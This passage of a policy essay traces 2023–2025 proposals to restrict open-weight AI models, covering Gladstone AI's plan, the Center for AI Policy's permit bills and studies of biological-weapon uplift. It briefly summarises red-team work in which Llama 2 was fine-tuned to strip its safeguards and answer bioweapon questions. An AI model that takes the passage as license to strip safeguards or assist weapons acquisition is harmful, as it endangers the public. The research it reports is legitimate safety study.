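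Some items on the list express what people in the movement wanted but are not rules that a legislature could have passed. Ladish wrote "We need government action on this asap" about a possible successor to LLaMA, and SaferAI's chief executive said he was fine "with developing and deploying open source up to somewhere around Llama-1". The PauseAI and StopAI positions would have restricted closed models as well, so they did not target open release in particular.

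1a3orn also wrote that the proposals would have "criminalized" open release. The passages quoted in the essay don't mention prison or a criminal conviction. The documents describe permits, duties and approvals, and a developer who ignored them might have faced only a civil penalty.

### Whether existing models were the target

People in the AI safety community gave a version of the reply that 1a3orn was attacking. In one online exchange, a defender said that nobody serious believed current models posed a significant biological risk, and that policy documents were about more capable systems. Another participant answered that the discussion often failed to separate the risks of existing and future systems. They found it very unclear which future models the community would allow anyone to publish, and thought this uncertainty explained much of the anxiety among supporters of open weights.

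The Center for AI Policy's first definition covered Llama 2, and the Center acknowledged the problem by changing it. 1a3orn's list mentions the first definition but not the promise to exempt existing models, under which Falcon 180B would probably have been exempt too. The record therefore supports the charge that safety groups proposed rules broad enough to cover existing models, but it gives much less support to the idea that they wanted to take those models away.

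The promised exemption for Llama 2 left unclear whether the maker of a new fine-tuned version that scored 72% on MMLU would need a permit. People usually modify open-weight models, and many of the 3,276 Llama 2 entries on Hugging Face were altered versions. Protecting only the original file would have helped little for users who valued open weights because they could change them.

Future models also soon became existing ones. Llama 2 had not been released when Ladish wanted the government to stop it, and by the end of 2023 thousands of projects depended on it. 1a3orn warned that the Center's 85% threshold would hold open models below the level of GPT-4. No open-weight model had reached that threshold at the time, but Meta's Llama 3.1 passed it six months later. A law drafted at the start of 2024 to cover only future models could easily have covered popular ones by the time it took effect.

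Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a later essay from a blog sympathetic to AI safety, gives a milder account of the movement, in which most safety organisations stayed neutral on open weights and the few whose policies were incompatible with them regarded this as collateral damage. This account fits Larsen's memo, which never mentions open weights, better than it fits the Center's reply on LessWrong, where the Center said openly that it wanted to stop the best open-weight model from improving.

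### The evidence on biological weapons

The risk of biological weapons was the most alarming argument for limiting open release. In late 2023 one participant in the debate thought it quite possible that this risk would lead the government to ban open models more capable than GPT-4 within two years, but it did not. The experiments behind the worry are now out of date because they tested 2023 models, which are far weaker than those of late 2026.

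Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked whether publishing the weights of future models would let many more people obtain pandemic agents. They held a hackathon at which 17 participants pretended to be terrorists trying to obtain a pandemic virus. The participants spent one to three hours putting the same openly malicious questions to the original Llama 2, which had Meta's safeguards, and to a version altered to answer them. The original usually refused. The researchers judged that the altered version gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed.

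The researchers concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would let more people acquire such agents, however well the developer had protected the models. They recommended laws making developers liable for catastrophic misuse of weights they had released, rather than a flat ban.

The obvious objection is that no group used only the internet. The experiment compared a model that refused with one that answered, so it could show that the safeguards mattered and did not survive release, but not whether the participants learned anything they could not have found in a few hours with a search engine. In the terms Kapoor and colleagues later used, it did not measure marginal risk. Nor did anyone test whether the participants had the laboratory skill to act on what they learned.

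Two studies in January 2024 added the missing comparison. One was *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) at the research institute RAND. Teams of three had seven weeks to plan an imaginary attack, with up to 80 hours of work per person. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, while two others each had the internet and one of two language models. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were with or without a language model.

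OpenAI's larger study, *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), randomly assigned 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The experts in the GPT-4 group had a research version that would answer dangerous questions, which makes the result more relevant to open weights than a test of the public product would have been. Average accuracy scores on a ten-point scale were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

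| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | 17 people | Llama 2 with and without safeguards | The altered model gave some people nearly all the key information |
| RAND, 2024 | Teams of three | Internet with and without a language model | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Internet with and without GPT-4 | Small gains, not significant |

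These results weaken the case for restricting the models of 2023, but they do not prove that those models gave no help. With about 25 experts in each group, OpenAI could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, and its sample did show a small average gain. RAND had even fewer teams to compare. OpenAI also had a stake in the result, although it concluded that the gain called for more research.

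Gopal and colleagues made a prediction about future models, which a null result on GPT-4 cannot refute. The studies gave a lawmaker in January 2024 little reason to restrict Llama 2 and no way to tell which later model would be the first to warrant restriction. An MMLU score of 70% or 85% did not help much, because the exam tests general academic knowledge and none of the three experiments examined what score would correspond to a real danger.

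## Gladstone AI's plan to outlaw publishing weights, March 2024

Two months after RAND and OpenAI published their biology experiments, Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials about AI, released a plan funded by the State Department. Its restrictions were at least as strict as most of those on 1a3orn's list. Gladstone wanted a federal agency to license advanced AI and a ban on training the very largest models. It also wanted the authorities to urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders.

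### The commission

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris had run an AI start-up until GPT-3 convinced them that AI was about to advance very quickly. They began briefing officials in 2021. Many agreed that the risks were serious but thought another department should deal with them, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Late that year the brothers found a willing office, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to monitor AI as well. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

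The third author was Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) spent thirteen months on the plan, *Defense in Depth*. They talked to more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments and at cloud companies, AI safety organisations and the leading AI companies. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media in *Avoiding extinction* that they also held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction attacked their analysis and recommendations. A disclaimer on the first page attributes the views to the authors, not to the State Department or the US government.

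Some company researchers anonymously told Gladstone alarming stories. At one company, staff joked that its poor security helped America's adversaries more than the adversaries' own efforts did. Gladstone also asked a few researchers how likely the world was to end up on a path to an AI catastrophe during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%.

In *On the Gladstone Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) wrote that he believed most of this but did not expect it to persuade an informed sceptic. The plan quotes three people who thought their companies were unprepared for loss of control, and a sceptic could assume they were the three most worried of the 200. Mowshowitz wanted to know what share of the others agreed.

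The interviews are less relevant to open release than to the rest of the plan, because they mostly describe carelessness inside companies that keep their weights private. The argument for a publication ban depends on what other people could do with a model after its developer published the weights.

### The case against open release

Gladstone had made that argument four months earlier in a background study for the same contract, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023). Harris, Harris and Beall argue that few organisations can afford to train a leading model but many can afford to adapt one, so publishing the weights removes most of the barrier for everyone at once. They call such a release "an irreversible proliferation event".

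Gladstone drew its evidence from the models of 2023. Researchers had fine-tuned Meta's leaked LLaMA for about $600 to produce Alpaca, which came close to ChatGPT on several tasks. Others had removed a model's safety training with less than a dollar of computing, in some cases by accident. Gladstone estimated that an open model could follow a closed one trained with similar compute after as little as nine months, the gap between GPT-3.5 and Falcon 180B. This estimate compares models by training compute, which is only a rough guide to ability.

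Gladstone AI concluded that testing a model before release would not settle whether it was safe, because someone could later add a dangerous skill that the tests had not found. It also thought the law might leave victims with no way to hold a developer responsible if a criminal misused its open model.

Jeremie Harris had already put the case to a Canadian parliamentary committee considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he argued that if publishing instructions for biological or nuclear weapons is illegal, then publishing a model that anyone can use to generate those instructions for a few hundred dollars should be illegal too. The comparison supports an American ban less well. US federal law punishes people for distributing such instructions if they intend them to be used in a violent crime, or know that the recipient intends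 to use them that way. A company that publishes a general-purpose model usually has no such intent and knows nothing about the people who download it.

Edouard Harris, one of the plan's authors, told VentureBeat that experimenting with open models had safety benefits, but that the risks would outweigh them as models became more powerful. Nobody then knew how to measure how dangerous a user could make an open model. Harris wanted early controls so that researchers could learn this and open releases could continue safely. By this reasoning, a ban might be temporary. OpenAI later attempted that measurement by trying to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it.

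### The five lines of effort

The plan divides its recommendations into five "lines of effort", meant to support one another:

1. **Interim safeguards.** Over one to three years, the executive branch would set up an observatory to monitor advanced AI, impose temporary safety rules on developers and tighten controls on AI chips.
2. **Preparedness.** Officials would receive training, agree on warning signs and write contingency plans for AI emergencies.
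3. **Research.** The government would pay for safety research and develop technical standards.
4. **Domestic law.** Congress would create a licensing agency and make developers liable for harm.
5. **International law.** The United States would seek a treaty, an international AI agency to check compliance, and joint supply controls with its allies.

Gladstone AI put the interim rules first because it expected Congress to move more slowly than the technology. It named existing laws that might give the president enough authority, including the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. If that failed, officials could ask companies to follow the safeguards voluntarily. Mowshowitz doubted that the leading companies would agree even to a voluntary pause at 10²⁶ FLOP without much stronger evidence of danger.

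### The agency and its powers

The fourth line of effort contains most of the permanent restrictions. The new agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA), would write rules and issue licences for developing and deploying advanced AI. Companies would need its permission to train or deploy a model above one compute threshold, and training above a higher threshold would be illegal. The agency could raise that higher limit as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

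Developers would also owe a civil duty of care to prevent accidental harm, stop their systems from breaking into other people's computers, safeguard their weights and keep out unauthorised users. Developers who breached this duty could have to pay damages. A developer whose model fell below the licensing threshold could choose to accept the stricter rules in exchange for protection from strict liability.

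Gladstone proposed making the worst violations felonies, which can bring more than a year in prison under US federal law. These violations include defying an official order to stop and breaching "the conditions", presumably those of a licence. Mowshowitz thought felony charges for ignoring a stop order were reasonable if the danger was as great as Gladstone believed, but that "the conditions" needed a tighter definition.

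In an emergency, the agency could suspend licences and order developers to take precautions or switch off particular capabilities. It could even halt AI development generally. A company could sue for its economic losses if the order proved unjustified. That would give officials some reason for restraint, although compensation years later might not save a small company.

### What the plan says about publication and prison

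TIME, which obtained the full document before its release, gives the most direct account of the proposed ban. It reports that the document says authorities should "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, for example under open-source licences, and that violations could bring jail time. This wording is more tentative than many headlines suggested. The executive summary calls for criminal and civil liability but does not list publication as an offence or mention prison.

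Even so, Edouard Harris told TIME that the recommendation was "extremely challenging" to make. He said the authors had spent a lot of time looking for alternatives but were swayed by how cheaply users could strip a model's safeguards.

Other parts of the plan would have restricted publication even without a specific ban from Congress. The civil duty to safeguard weights might alone have made open release unlawful, since a developer can hardly safeguard weights while offering them for download. Mowshowitz read the duty that way. The agency could also have forbidden publication as a condition of a licence. If breaching such a condition was a felony, a developer who published the weights could have gone to prison.

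The plan rejects limits on distributing or using open models after release as unworkable, which leaves the first publication as the point to intervene. That fits the cases of DeCSS and the Liberator plans, where the authorities acted only after copies had spread.

### From breakout time to compute thresholds

Harris and colleagues use the "AI breakout timeline" to decide how strict the rules should be. This is the time somebody would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best one in existence. Nuclear experts use a similar term for the time a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. A longer breakout time gives the government more warning. The plan's example rules aim to make training an equivalent of GPT-4 take 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

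A regulator can work backwards from such a target. The research group Epoch estimated that GPT-4's training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Eighteen months is about 4.73 × 10⁷ seconds, so someone who needed the whole period would be computing at a rate of

(2.1 × 10²⁵) ÷ (4.73 × 10⁷) ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Matching GPT-4 in 18 months with OpenAI's methods would take roughly 1,100 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of the time, if each sustained about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice. If the rules kept everyone without a licence below that number, nobody using those methods could secretly match GPT-4 in less than 18 months.

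But a rule-breaker with better methods might need only a tenth of the compute, in which case the same chips would finish in about eight weeks. To restore the 18 months, the regulator would have to cut the limit to about 110 chips. Such worst-case assumptions explain why a threshold meant to keep people from building GPT-4 can be well below the compute that GPT-4 used.

Published weights undermine this calculation, because someone who can download a model equal to GPT-4 doesn't need 18 months or any chips for training. A somewhat weaker open model also saves time, because a developer can continue training it or use its outputs as training data. So anyone who wants to preserve a long breakout time has a reason to restrict publication as well as hardware.

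The plan illustrates the approach with four tiers. Mowshowitz accepted the structure but thought the thresholds far too low, and suggested others.

| Tier | Gladstone's example | Mowshowitz's alternative | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10²³ FLOP | Below 10²⁴ | Open release probably allowed |
| 2 | From 10²³ | From 10²⁴ | Some duties, including an MMLU test |
| 3 | From 10²⁴, or 70% on MMLU | From 10²⁵ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁶ | Strict safeguards, open release probably forbidden |
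| 4 | From 10²⁵ | From 10²⁷ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁸ | No training for now |

Gladstone AI wrote that a leak of a Tier 3 model's weights "could create significant national security risk". Mowshowitz replied that GPT-3.5 belonged in that tier, and that publishing its weights would not be very dangerous in early 2024 and would be mostly irrelevant a year later. His prediction about irrelevance was sound, because the best open models soon surpassed GPT-3.5.

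TIME described the training ban differently, giving as an example a limit just above the compute used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. But Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used about twice the 10²⁵ FLOP at which Tier 4 begins. The two accounts may rest on different estimates of GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI has never disclosed. A limit above GPT-4 would have banned only larger training runs, while one below it would also have made it illegal to train the leading models of the day again.

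Edouard Harris replied to Mowshowitz online that the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". He said they showed how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of thresholds, and that the document said so in several places. The field was changing too fast, he added, to recommend specific figures that might be out of date within months.

Mowshowitz accepted the correction but warned that readers would treat the examples as proposals anyway. He thought it would have been better to use numbers the authors would choose if they had to set a rule that day. The Center for AI Safety had run into the same problem with its own example of 10²³ FLOP. Readers can still infer from an illustrative number which models the authors think a law might reasonably cover, but Gladstone did not ask Congress to ban publication above 10²⁴ FLOP.

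### Where real models would fall

The example tiers quickly became outdated, as a comparison with real models shows. The compute figures for the open models below use the standard estimate of 6 × active parameters × training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, for example, activates 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

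| Model | Release | Weights published? | Estimated training compute | Example tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | Yes | 8.4 × 10²³ | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Yes | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Yes | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | Yes | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3 |

Llama 2 narrowly avoided Tier 3, but its better fine-tuned versions would have qualified because of their MMLU scores. The Center for AI Policy's first definition had also covered those versions for the same reason.

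The plan's example rules would have made it illegal to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published just over four months after the plan appeared. They would have allowed a licensed company to train DeepSeek-V3, which followed five months later. In DeepSeek's own tests, that model matched or beat Meta's on most benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the compute.

V4-Pro is far more capable than GPT-4 but, on this count, stays just below the level at which training becomes illegal. The same fixed threshold can therefore be too strict for an old model and too lenient for a new one. The MMLU test doesn't solve this, because it would put almost every capable model in Tier 3 but has no higher score that would move the most dangerous ones into Tier 4.

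Gladstone AI wanted the agency to adjust the thresholds as technology advanced. It also suggested that the agency consider blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, including FlashAttention, a widely used method for running models faster. The company conceded that blocking publication could harm American industry and might prove unworkable. TIME also quotes its admission that, if algorithms keep improving, it could "ultimately become impractical" to contain advanced AI by controlling compute.

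Updating thresholds over time works less well for open weights, because lowering the threshold later comes too late for models already published. An agency that took the breakout argument seriously would therefore want a low publication threshold from the start, even if it was willing to adjust its other thresholds gradually.

The 10²⁵ threshold for Tier 4 was also much stricter than government rules at the time. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes, but a company that exceeds it takes on extra duties and may still train the model. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its main threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and required companies above it only to report to the government.

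### Reception

The plan got more attention than earlier proposals because of the State Department's role. In an exclusive, TIME presented it as a government-commissioned warning of an "extinction-level threat", and many outlets repeated the phrase. The Decoder used the subheading "Prison for open-source AI?" in *Banning open source AI models* and pointed out that the measure would affect Meta, which was then preparing Llama 3.

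Greg Allen, who directed an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training above a threshold without an outside shock. Allen was more sympathetic to the proposal on open weights and agreed that they made AI risks harder for policymakers to manage. But US law has limited reach, and he asked whether a ban would just send the open-source community to Europe.

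That objection has since become stronger, because an American ban could not have stopped the releases of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Gladstone proposed extending the rules to other countries by treaty. Mowshowitz agreed that international rules were the right goal but found no explanation of why China would sign. Lower thresholds would make agreement even harder, since other countries would have to give up models they could already build.

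Mowshowitz also objected that the low thresholds would give the owners of GPT-4 and Gemini a permanent monopoly if those models stayed in use while the law forbade anyone to train an equivalent. Mowshowitz considered withdrawing the models no more realistic. Another objection was that strict American limits would push development abroad, though Mowshowitz expected most of it to go to Britain and other friendly countries. Mowshowitz still preferred the plan to doing nothing, provided other countries joined, and recommended agreeing on the structure and then "talking price" on the thresholds.

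Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, which depended on releasing its models openly, read the document itself and commented at length on its thresholds. Edouard Harris said the correction about illustrative numbers also applied to most of Brooks's commentary. Others in the field would soon campaign more widely against such rules. But even a reader with no stake could reasonably have worried about the plan, because its worked example came so close to covering Llama 2.

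Some experts liked the plan more than its rhetoric. David Bader, who directs a data science institute at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet that there was "a lot of hype" but also many real threats (*Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, 2024). The Center for AI Policy went further and published a model bill on the same day, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), to match the plan's fourth line of effort.

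Two government officials commented to the press, and neither endorsed a publication ban. The State Department did not answer TIME's questions about the plan or about whether the bureau had decided to monitor AI. An official later stressed to CNN, in a story carried by KRDO, that the document did not represent the government's views. White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson pointed to Biden's executive order, calling it the "most significant action any government in the world has taken" on AI, according to The Business Standard's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans*.

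### What the authors did next

Beall had left Gladstone by the time the plan came out. The day it was published, he launched Americans for AI Safety, a political fundraising group that aimed to raise millions of dollars and get an AI safety law through Congress by the end of 2024. Congress passed no such law that year. The Harris brothers told VentureBeat that they would focus on briefing Congress and the executive branch, and might update their recommendations.

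Their later public work was more about theft than open release. In June 2024 they told The Washington Times (2024) that security at AI companies was lax and that some staff took their work laptops to a nearby Starbucks. In April 2025 they published *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report on how the United States could protect an effort to build superhuman AI from Chinese spying and sabotage. Security that stops a rival from stealing a company's weights would not prevent the company from publishing them.

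## The Center for AI Policy's permit bills, April 2024 to 2025

The Center for AI Policy turned Gladstone's outline of a licensing agency into a draft bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It posted the bill in March 2024 and formally launched it on 9 April. In March, the Center said the bill corresponded to the fourth line of effort in Gladstone's 284-page plan, though it did not endorse the whole plan. The Center's *Model Legislation* (2024), the web page for the April launch, does not mention Gladstone, but the bill used Gladstone's name for the new agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration.

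Jason Green-Lowe, the lawyer who ran the Center for AI Policy, argued in its *Release* (2024) that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk on their own. The bill would require them to get the agency's permission to train, keep or release a powerful model. No clause bans publishing weights outright. The effect on open-weight developers would depend on how officials scored their applications, which readers of the bill disagreed about.

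### How the bill classes a model

Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2024) goes through the bill section by section and quotes many of its clauses. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, makes a good test case, supposing Congress had passed the bill in time.

Section 3(u) sorts models into tiers. A model whose final training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP starts in Tier 1 and faces no restrictions. A model at or above that figure belongs in Tier 2, unless it comes very close to the frontier or has a capability that could pose a major security risk, in which case it belongs in Tier 3. Mowshowitz thought 10²⁴ was too low, despite having suggested the same figure for Gladstone's second tier a month earlier.

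Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 38 times the Tier 2 minimum. Under section 7, Meta would have had to register its training plan in advance, giving the maximum compute, the location and the model's purpose. It would also have had to give the model's final benchmark scores, even though registration comes before training. Meta would then have had to test the model every month. If the model reached 80% on any benchmark listed in section 3, it would have entered Tier 3, and Meta would have had to stop training and notify the agency. The model would probably have entered Tier 3 anyway, since Meta advertised it as the first open model at the frontier.

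The smallest version of Llama 3.1 has eight billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta could have published it without a permit. The group had evidently learned from 2023, when its first definition covered Llama 2. Section 8(c)(1) also exempts existing systems. It is less clear whether someone who fine-tuned an exempt model after the law took effect would have needed a permit, because a substantial change to a model requires a new one.

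Section 9 adds a class of "extremely high-concern" systems, which the agency would have a year to define. The agency would have 30 months to decide when anyone could deploy them, considering factors such as whether the developer had a mathematical proof that the system was safe. Mowshowitz expected no system in this class to pass for the time being, so the section would in effect forbid their release, open or closed.

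### Four permits for one model

A Tier 3 model needs four separate permits under section 8(a).

| Permit | What it covers | What officials score |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, 8(b)(1) and 8(g) | One particular collection of machines | Customer checks, cybersecurity, protection against theft |
| Training, 8(b)(2) and 8(i) | One system, with its features declared in advance | Predicted capabilities, compute budget, plans for halting if predictions fail |
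| Weights, 8(b)(4) and 8(h) | Possession of one set of weights | Knowing who the customers are, preventing theft, keeping out people without permits, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment, 8(b)(3) and 8(j) | One final version, for a specific set of users | Evidence of safety, and control over the model after release |

The weights permit creates the most difficulty for an open release. It covers possession, and officials score applicants partly on whether they limit access to people who have their own permits. If Meta put the weights online, almost everyone who downloaded them would lack a permit. Section 15(c) also makes it a misdemeanour to use or improve a frontier model without a permit. A hobbyist who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B could therefore have committed an offence even if Meta had not.

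Section 8(d)(1) offers a form of less than two pages for systems such as self-driving cars, fraud detection and search engines. Section 8(d)(6) exempts open-source developers from application fees, although it doesn't say how much the fees would be. This exemption would have helped Meta little, since Meta could easily have paid a fee and would still have had to complete the rest of the application.

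Officials could also require insurance, outside audits or limits on compute. Section 8(f) lets them consider the applicant's reputation and its record of forecasting what its models can do. Mowshowitz worried that an administration could use this to refuse applicants it disliked or shut out newcomers. He admitted that the alternative is a fixed list of rules that a determined company can get around.

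### Who decides, and how fast

Section 10 gives the decision to "AI Judges", who are human. The agency would pick three at random for each application and hire private technical evaluators to help them. The panel would have 60 days to approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. Meta's reviews could have taken 120 days in total if it had applied for hardware and training together, then for weights and deployment together once the model was finished. Four separate applications made one after another could have taken 240 days. The drafters also allowed for the possibility that the agency would have too few staff to meet the deadline.

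An applicant who lost could appeal under section 11 to a permanent board, which could reconsider the case from scratch, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards, because criminal courts give defendants several chances in order to avoid convicting an innocent person, whereas the worst mistake here would be to approve a dangerous model. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, noted that it partly addressed this by giving a second official at the agency legal standing to challenge a head who was not cautious enough.

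### What happens to open weights

Llama 3.1 405B would have had the most trouble with the deployment permit. Section 8(j) lists the criteria officials should score, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't meet most of them.

| What officials score under 8(j) | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the model reliably behaves as intended | Users can train the good behaviour away |
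| A plan for tracing its use | Meta cannot see who runs a copy |
| A plan to keep it out of countries without adequate AI safety laws | People there can download it |
| A plan to prevent later changes that add risk | Anyone can change it |
| A plan to monitor it and shut it down | Meta can do neither |
| Danger that it speeds up AI development or spreads by itself | Depends on the model |
| Danger of a direct catastrophe, such as a biological attack | Depends on the model |

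Mowshowitz concluded that an open release would get no credit on the first five and that, for the law to make sense, publishing a Tier 3 model's weights "must be illegal, period." Mowshowitz did not mean this as a criticism. Anyone who thinks these models are dangerous will want some control over them after release, and open-weight developers deliberately give up that control. Mowshowitz added that people who see little catastrophic risk in future models should oppose every version of the bill.

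Section 8(k) of the bill directs officials to weigh the benefits of open development against the risk that nobody could withdraw a dangerous model, and section 8(k)(3) rules out automatic decisions. Mowshowitz treated these clauses as a polite fiction, and it is hard to see how a panel that took the listed factors seriously could have approved Llama 3.1 405B for download. But the bill sets no threshold for approval and does not say how much each factor counts. The president would appoint the head of the agency, with the Senate's consent, so one administration might have approved open releases that the next refused.

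A panel could also have approved the model on condition that Meta kept the weights on its own servers.

### Liability, crimes and emergencies

A permit would not have protected Meta from lawsuits. Section 14(a) imposes a duty of care and strict liability, with an exception for honest error, and allows punitive damages. Liability is joint and several, so a victim can collect the full amount from any responsible party. If a criminal had fine-tuned Llama and used it in an attack, the victims could have sued Meta, which has far more money than the criminal. The section specifically rules out open-source status as a defence. Mowshowitz supported liability in principle but suspected that this version went too far.

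Section 15(b) lists the felonies, which carry 10 to 25 years in prison:

- defying an emergency order
- training a model after the agency has refused a permit
- knowingly breaking the conditions of a permit
- lying on an application, or falsely promising to take safety precautions

Publishing the weights is not on the list, but if Meta's permit had required it to keep the weights private, knowingly releasing them would have been a felony. The misdemeanours in section 15(c), which carry six months to a year, include working on a frontier model without a permit and deliberately lowering a model's test scores to escape scrutiny. Mowshowitz wanted the second of these to be a felony. He also noticed that a developer who never applied for a permit would face a misdemeanour charge, while one who applied, was refused and carried on would face a felony charge. That would give a developer who expected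 a refusal some reason not to apply. One commenter on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, the LessWrong copy of the post, thought some of the penalties were too weak.

Under section 16 the president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. The government could then suspend permits, seize weights, limit access to hardware or stop frontier development. Seizing weights would have achieved little if the developer, like Meta, had already published them.

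### The exchange with Neil Chilson

The bill's opponents reacted quickly. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "abjectly unconstitutional" form of prior restraint, the legal term for requiring permission before someone speaks or publishes. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had seen in his career. He expanded on this criticism a few months later in the Reason article *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. In a letter to the editor, Green-Lowe called the article "deeply misleading" and disputed three of its claims.

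Chilson wrote that the agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe answered that the bill explicitly exempts weather models. Section 8(d)(1) lists weather forecasting as an example of a system that qualifies for the short form, so on that clause alone the developer of a very large weather model would still have had to file that form. The developer of a weather model below 10²⁴ FLOP would not have had to file anything. Chilson exaggerated the burden, and Green-Lowe slightly overstated the exemption.

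The dispute over open source is more important. According to Chilson, open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false, and pointed out that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. Neither point addresses whether projects would have to track their users. Under sections 8(h) and 8(j), applicants would be scored on whether they know who their customers are and can trace how people use the model. Chilson was wrong to suggest that every project would face this, since it applies only to models that need permits. A low score on one item also would not mean automatic refusal. Still, a developer seeking approval for a Tier 3 model would have had a strong reason to identify users, which is impossible if anyone can download the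 model.

Chilson and Green-Lowe also disagreed about the agency's emergency powers. Chilson wrote that the agency's head could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months without asking anyone. Green-Lowe replied that such an order would lapse after two months unless the president approved it. On both accounts, the agency's head could act without asking the president first. Mowshowitz's account of section 16 describes only the president's powers, so it does not settle the disagreement.

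Green-Lowe's letter leaves out Chilson's complaints about Congress and the courts, which were some of his better ones. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a new regulation and stops the agency from issuing substantially the same one again. Reason reported that the bill would exempt the agency from this law. This overstates the change, because section 6(f) lets the agency skip the usual waiting period but Congress could still cancel the rule afterwards. However, under the same section, a rule doesn't count as substantially the same if one important threshold differs by at least 20%. If Congress cancelled a rule that applied from 10²⁵ FLOP, the agency could issue it again at 1.2 × 10²⁵. Developers who quadrupled their training compute every year would cover that difference in about seven weeks. Mowshowitz, who defended most of the bill, agreed with Chilson on this point and wanted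 the clause removed.

Chilson was also largely right that the rules would be easier to tighten than to loosen. Under section 6(i), a court could set aside a stricter definition or scoring rule only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would not pose major security risks, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Section 8(c) would require the agency to check every year whether its thresholds were strict enough, but not whether they were stricter than necessary.

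Readers who liked the bill still wanted changes. A political professional whom Mowshowitz consulted called it "a very good v1" but thought an existing agency should run the system. Mowshowitz considered the bill serious and thoughtful, but thought its main weakness was leaving so many of the requirements for the agency to decide later.

### The 2025 version

A year later the group started again with a shorter reach. The Center for AI Policy (2025) published the Responsible AI Act of 2025 on 29 April, three months into Donald Trump's second term. Green-Lowe, in an appeal for donations that spring, described the new version as more "Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. A developer would now go through these steps before deploying a frontier model:

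1. An independent auditor examines the model and certifies that its safeguards are good enough to prevent a catastrophe.
2. A small federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, checks whether the audit is accurate and complete.
3. The office can demand further safeguards.
4. If it is satisfied, it issues a deployment permit.

Green-Lowe reasoned that outside evaluators have little bargaining power because companies invite them in voluntarily. They often get a prototype instead of the finished model and have to rush the work. If a company could not deploy without a satisfactory audit, it would have to give auditors proper access. An auditor who depends on AI companies for business might still be lenient, so the system would depend heavily on the office's ability to spot a bad audit. The bill would let the office hire technical staff quickly and pay them more than the government normally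 does.

The new bill is also softer in other ways. According to Chilson, the 2024 bill made it a crime to buy or sell even one covered chip without the right form. The new bill would require reports only from wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialised chips in a quarter. Private parties could sue over an AI disaster only as a group with at least $1 billion in tangible damage, though the federal government could sue on the public's behalf. The emergency provisions include compensation for innocent parties.

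The biggest change for open weights is an exemption for developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. DeepSeek had put the cost of V3's final training run at less than $6 million, and even a leading closed model cost hundreds of millions. If the limit applies to each model, the bill would have covered few if any existing open-weight models. If it applies to a company's total spending on training, the bill might have covered Meta, but not most other publishers of open models. The 2024 bill, which used a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and a capability test, could have covered DeepSeek-V3, at least if an American company had sought to release it.

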